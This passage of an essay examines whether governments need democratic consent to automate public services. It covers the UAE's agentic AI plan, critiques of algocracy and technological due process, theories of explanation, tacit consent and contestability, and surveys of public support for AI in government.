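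Better services are nearly the whole justification for the UAE's plan. The country is a federation of hereditary monarchies with a largely advisory national assembly, so its government cannot claim an electoral mandate as a British council can.

Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital affairs, call the plan "reckless". Besides Robodebt, they cite the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused about 35,000 families of fraud. They also cite Arkansas and Idaho, where algorithms replaced nurses in assessing disabled people and cut some people's home care by 20 to 50%. Their main worries about agentic AI are that one error can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, that a chain of automated steps makes the cause hard to trace, and that citizens must prove their innocence to a machine.

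The cases show how bad the results of automation can be, but Ramos and Stojmenova Duh chose failures, so the cases don't show how often automated services go wrong or whether staff do better. The UAE could also fairly reply that the AI systems of 2026 are far more capable than Robodebt's simple arithmetic. Their criticism of the plan's targets is harder to answer, because a ministry can adopt AI quickly and master it thoroughly while refusing pensions to people who qualify. A government that justifies automation only by its results needs to publish how many decisions were wrong, how long it took to correct them and how both figures compare with those of the old service, so that residents can check that justification.

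### Too many questions

People may want public control over AI without wanting to be consulted about it often. Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use. Governments mostly use AI within systems that were already coercive, so he thinks it creates no new need for legitimation. He also argues that wider participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions and take time and money, which some people have far more of than others. He would rather make those institutions more democratic.

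Public participation can favour organised groups. Suppose a change to traffic-light timings would help 15,000 people who cross a main road on foot and slow down 1,000 members of a motorists' club. If 2% of the pedestrians and 40% of the club's members answer a consultation, the council receives 300 replies in favour and 400 against.

In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight sceptical arguments about democratising AI sound plausible but rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks and warn only against dismissing it too soon. Stone and Mittelstadt dispute Himmelreich's claim that AI creates no new need for legitimation. They argue that a supplier that gains power over residents is a new party, even if the state was already coercing them.

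Fatigue is a good reason not to vote on every system, but a weaker reason not to vote on the weights. Councillors could decide once each term how to weigh a pedestrian's minute against a driver's, and every signal project could then use that figure. Stone and Mittelstadt propose something similar, modelled on insurance regulation. Legislators decide who may sell insurance, how much capital an insurer must hold and what discrimination is unlawful, but they do not set each customer's premium. Elected bodies could likewise set the general terms for automated systems and leave the technical work to experts. Stone and Mittelstadt agree with Himmelreich in relying on institutions that already exist.

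### Decisions that people cannot follow

Those who think existing mandates are not enough have varied complaints. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, lists error, bias and dependence on suppliers among them, along with the inability of opaque AI to give reasons as a democracy requires. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, builds an argument on that last complaint. "Algocracy" is his word for a system in which algorithms shape and limit people's part in public decisions. In outline, he argues:

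1. A decision-making procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. The more a government relies on algorithmic systems, the less people can do either.
3. Therefore reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to any shelf with space. Workers know that this saves room, but they cannot find anything without the software's directions. He thinks citizens in an algocracy would be in the same position, and that they need to know more than a system's general purpose. They need to be able to examine the factors behind its decisions, though not every detail. He doubts that human review would solve the problem, because either the reviewers cannot follow the system, or only a few experts can and everyone else has to trust them.

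He grants that algorithms can catch tax evaders, reduce some human bias and help electricity grids use more renewable energy, and he does not conclude that governments should stop using them. But he concludes that people may lose some of their control and understanding in exchange for these gains, and that none of the remedies he considers is likely to prevent this by itself.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it leads to a violation of something the public is owed. This seems right for some uses. Pedestrians would have little reason to complain if a program prevented collisions at a junction by a method that nobody understood, but they would have good reason if its opacity concealed that their waiting time had a weight of zero. Volkov also doubts that algorithms have the obligations that human rulers have,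 but a city that delegates control of its traffic signals to software still has those obligations.

The optimisers in public services are also easier to understand than Danaher's argument assumes. Anyone can understand that signal software counts vehicles and not pedestrians, even though nobody can follow every queue it predicts. A model may use 200 factors to predict who will miss an appointment, but the rule that the patients least likely to attend share a slot is simple. In these cases secrecy is a bigger obstacle than complexity, and a public body can end it by publishing the rule. However, Danaher also requires that people can take part, and publishing a rule does not give them a say in it.

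### Rules that programmers change

American administrative law protects people in two ways. Before an agency decides an individual case, it must give the person notice and a hearing. Before it makes a general rule, it usually has to let the public comment. In *Technological Due Process*, the law professor Danielle Citron describes the two procedures as complementary, since each makes up for the limits of the other. She argues that automation damages both:

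1. Agencies should make general rules with public participation and decide individual cases with notice and a hearing.
2. Programmers inevitably change rules when they turn them into code, and the public, elected officials and courts cannot review the changes.
3. Hearings do not repair this, because people receive too little information and hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right.
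4. Therefore people become subject to rules that passed through neither procedure, and the law needs new safeguards.

Citron also criticises the test that American courts use to decide how much procedure a person is due. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, they weigh what an extra safeguard would do for the person against what it would cost the government. Suppose an expert examination of a benefits program costs $100,000 and a claimant stands to lose $2,000. The examination looks far too expensive for her case alone. But if the same fault affects 5,000 claimants, they stand to lose $10 million, 100 times the cost.

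An agency could answer that its clerks have always had to interpret rules, and that nobody expects a public consultation on how each of them reads a form. But a clerk's misreading affects only her own cases. Consulting the public on every line of code would be impractical, though it is reasonable when the code settles something important that the written rule left open, as a weight often does. Citron's remedy is still a set of legal safeguards, and an agency could provide them all without a public vote.

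In a later article, *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) turn from individual rights to the agencies themselves. Legislators gave agencies power because agencies have expertise and can respond quickly to new conditions. They argue that an agency that automates gives up both and so undermines the case for its own authority. They would still let agencies adopt modern technology, but only tools that strengthen the qualities that justify the agencies' power.

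Stone and Mittelstadt object that expertise concerns how well somebody uses a power, not whether they are entitled to it. An agency that understood its software perfectly would still need authorisation. This is correct but does not fully answer Calo and Citron. If legislators delegated a decision to an agency because of its expertise, the agency loses the reason for its mandate when it loses that expertise. Similarly, a patient who agreed to an operation by a senior surgeon has not agreed to one by a trainee. How far this applies depends on the agency. The Manchester engineers who rejected much of Google's advice had kept their expertise. A city with nobody left to question its supplier has a weaker claim that its old mandate covers the new arrangement.

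### The duty to explain power

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from the relation between those who govern and those they govern. He argues:

1. People may govern others only if those others have authorised them, and only within rules that the community has set.
2. A community cannot authorise, limit or withdraw a power if it cannot find out how the power works and who holds it.
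3. Therefore people who govern by means of software must be able to explain their decisions to any reasonably competent member of the community.

Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record of it. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter and says he is a constable, but neither of you can prove it. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constables any authority, rather than giving it to them in secret. He compares authorisation to consent, which is doubtful when the person giving it does not know what she is agreeing to.

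Two parts of his account apply especially well to shared services. He thinks public bodies owe explanations mainly to the whole community, not just to the person a decision affects. He also thinks that when decisions matter little individually but a lot together, explaining the system is more urgent than explaining any single decision. A city would therefore do better to explain how much weight its traffic signals give pedestrians than to tell one pedestrian why she waited 70 seconds.

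Many people care more about accuracy than explanation, as the citizens' juries did in the stroke and kidney cases. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case because researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have good reasons to trust their doctors, and both sides want the patient to recover. He adds that a wise and kind dictator is still a dictator. Traffic signals meet only part of his standard for tolerating opacity. A city can measure delay before and after a change, but drivers and pedestrians want different things from the same light, so the measurements cannot show that the city was right to favour one group.

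Lazar wants an audit trail that leads from each decision back to the public's authorisation. That trail could end at a general statute, so the public would not have to vote on every system. But if authorisation has to be informed, as he holds, a general mandate does not cover choices that the public had no way to discover.

### Silence as consent

A government might claim that residents have already agreed to its software by using its services and not complaining. Locke's argument about tacit consent can be extended in this way:

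1. Anyone who freely enjoys the benefits of a government's territory consents to its rules.
2. Residents enjoy the roads, the power supply and the clinics.
3. Therefore they consent to the rules by which these services run, including rules in software.

Simmons denies that enjoying a benefit is the same as consenting. He accepts that silence can express consent, as when the chairman of a board proposes moving a meeting, asks for objections and hears none. For silence to count, the members must know that he is asking for their agreement. They must also have a reasonable time and an easy way to object, and objecting must not harm them too much. The table applies these conditions to a traffic light and a thermostat contract.

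| Condition | Pedestrian at a light | Customer who joined a thermostat programme | Tenant whose landlord joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that someone is asking for her agreement | No | Yes, when she joined | No |
| Knows what she would be agreeing to | Rarely, since few cities publish weights | Partly, if she read the terms | No |
| Has time and an easy way to refuse | No | Usually, by leaving the programme | Only if she finds out how |
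| Can refuse at reasonable cost | No, because she has to cross | Usually, since she loses only a small payment | Perhaps not, if the landlord controls the account |

The pedestrian fails every test, however many years she uses the crossing. The customer gave express consent when she joined, so her silence matters only as evidence that she still agrees. If she read a yearly reminder of the terms and could leave without penalty, her silence would largely meet Simmons's conditions. The reminder would do little to show that the tenant consents unless the company also sent it to her and let her refuse.

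Stone and Mittelstadt point out that poorer people tend to have fewer alternatives, so a test based on consent will fail most often for them. For example, a resident without a car has to use a bad crossing that her neighbour can avoid by driving.

Locke's argument could extend to the UAE, where most residents are foreigners who chose to come. They resemble his traveller more than people who have never left their country of birth do. But those who came before April 2026 could not have agreed to a plan that did not yet exist, and a worker who objects to it may have to give up her job and home to leave.

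A city could more fairly treat silence as consent if it asked residents as a group. It could publish the proposed weights, deliver a notice to every home and allow three months for objections. Few objections would then be some evidence of consent, though weaker evidence than a vote, because some people would never open the notice.

### The power to contest

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit offers a position between relying on old mandates and requiring new consent. In *Republicanism* (1997) he describes freedom as the absence of domination, which is a condition in which someone else can interfere in your life as they please. He applies the idea to governments as follows:

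1. Power over people is objectionable when nobody can check its holder.
2. People who can effectively contest a decision have a check on that power, even if they never consented to it.
3. Therefore the power to contest can do some of the work of prior consent.

Pettit holds that contesting is effective only if the government gives reasons that people can challenge, people have channels for challenging them, and a forum exists that will hear the challenge properly and can act on it. His position is attractive for automated services because people often discover what they object to only when they see it, as Boston's parents did. It also means that other people don't have to study systems that cause no trouble.

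A thermostat with a working override comes close to his ideal, since a customer who feels too hot can reverse the decision herself within seconds. Predictive overbooking is at the other extreme, because patients cannot contest a double booking they do not know about, even if the hospital has an excellent complaints procedure.

When a rule affects many people, one successful challenge may change it for all of them. Suppose a hospital's rule harms 10,000 patients, and each has an independent chance of one in 100,000 of discovering the harm and challenging the rule. By the formula used earlier for rare errors, the chance of any challenge is only about 10%. If the hospital published waiting times by group, and this raised each patient's chance to one in 1,000, a challenge would be almost certain. Invisible harm is therefore a serious weakness in Pettit's position, but publishing the right figures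 can greatly reduce it, as long as the forum can change the rule and not just one patient's appointment.

Publication does not help people who suffered before anyone looked, and a later challenge cannot restore their lost time or health. In the extreme case of the liver-offering scheme, a patient who died waiting could not contest anything. Lazar raises a more basic difficulty by treating contestability and authorisation as separate requirements of legitimate power. In his view, a body that answered every challenge could still lack the right to decide. A public body that accepted both points would seek advance approval for rules whose harm is hard to see or impossible to undo, and would rely more on later challenges for the rest.

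### What citizens think

Two surveys give some indication of which of these views the public holds, though both asked about AI in general and neither asked whether a particular system needs consent. König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government and politics*, surveyed 1,115 people in Germany. They rated six uses of AI, from routine administrative work to taking decisions in place of politicians, on a five-point scale. Only routine administrative work scored above the midpoint on average, and support fell as the AI's authority grew. About 10% gave replacing politicians a score of 3 or more, which includes people who were neutral.

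König also measured how far each person favoured five ideas of democracy:

- liberal, with many competing views and continual argument over decisions;
- technocratic, with experts finding the best policy;
- populist, with politics carrying out the people's one true will;
- majoritarian-relativist, with government giving people whatever most of them currently want;
- post-democratic, with professional politicians getting on with the job and leaving citizens in peace.

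People's ideas about democracy made almost no difference to their support for AI in administration or as an aid to political decisions. General optimism about AI mattered far more. But when the AI would replace politicians, people who favoured liberal or populist democracy were more opposed, and people who favoured majoritarian-relativist or post-democratic ideas were more supportive.

Support for technocracy had no clear effect at any level, which surprised König because many scholars regard government by AI as a form of technocracy. He suggests that people who want experts in charge are thinking of human experts. If so, public support for expert agencies does not automatically extend to software, although the argument from existing mandates might lead a government to expect it to.

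Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm*, asked people in the UK and Japan two similar questions in November 2024. On a scale from 1 to 5, support for AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions averaged 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan. Support for AI or robots that take decisions for politicians averaged 1.40 in the UK and 2.21 in Japan. Nearly four in five British respondents chose the lowest answer to the second question. The analysis excluded people who skipped a question or answered "don't know", a quarter of the British sample, so it may underrepresent undecided people.

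Trust in government made little difference to British respondents' willingness to hand decisions to AI. Pickering and colleagues found that, after allowing for respondents' attitudes to AI, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale went with 0.05 more support for AI that helps politicians. The most trusting people would therefore score only 0.3 higher than the least trusting, while those who most believed that AI is beneficial would score about 1.4 higher than those who least believed it. For AI that makes the decisions itself, trust made no measurable difference in the UK and a small one in Japan.

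König cites surveys by IE University in which about half of Europeans approved of replacing members of parliament with AI. But the question was about cutting the number of members and giving their seats to an AI, so some respondents may simply have wanted fewer politicians.

In both surveys, people were more willing to let AI assist with political decisions than take them over, a distinction similar to Majone's between the work of experts and the work of politicians. Traffic signals look like routine administration, which the German respondents accepted most readily, but choosing the weights is closer to the decisions they wanted people to make. Researchers could test whether the public sees it that way by telling half of a survey's respondents that software times the lights and the other half that it decides how much a pedestrian's minute counts against a driver's, then asking both groups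 whether their council should have to vote on it.
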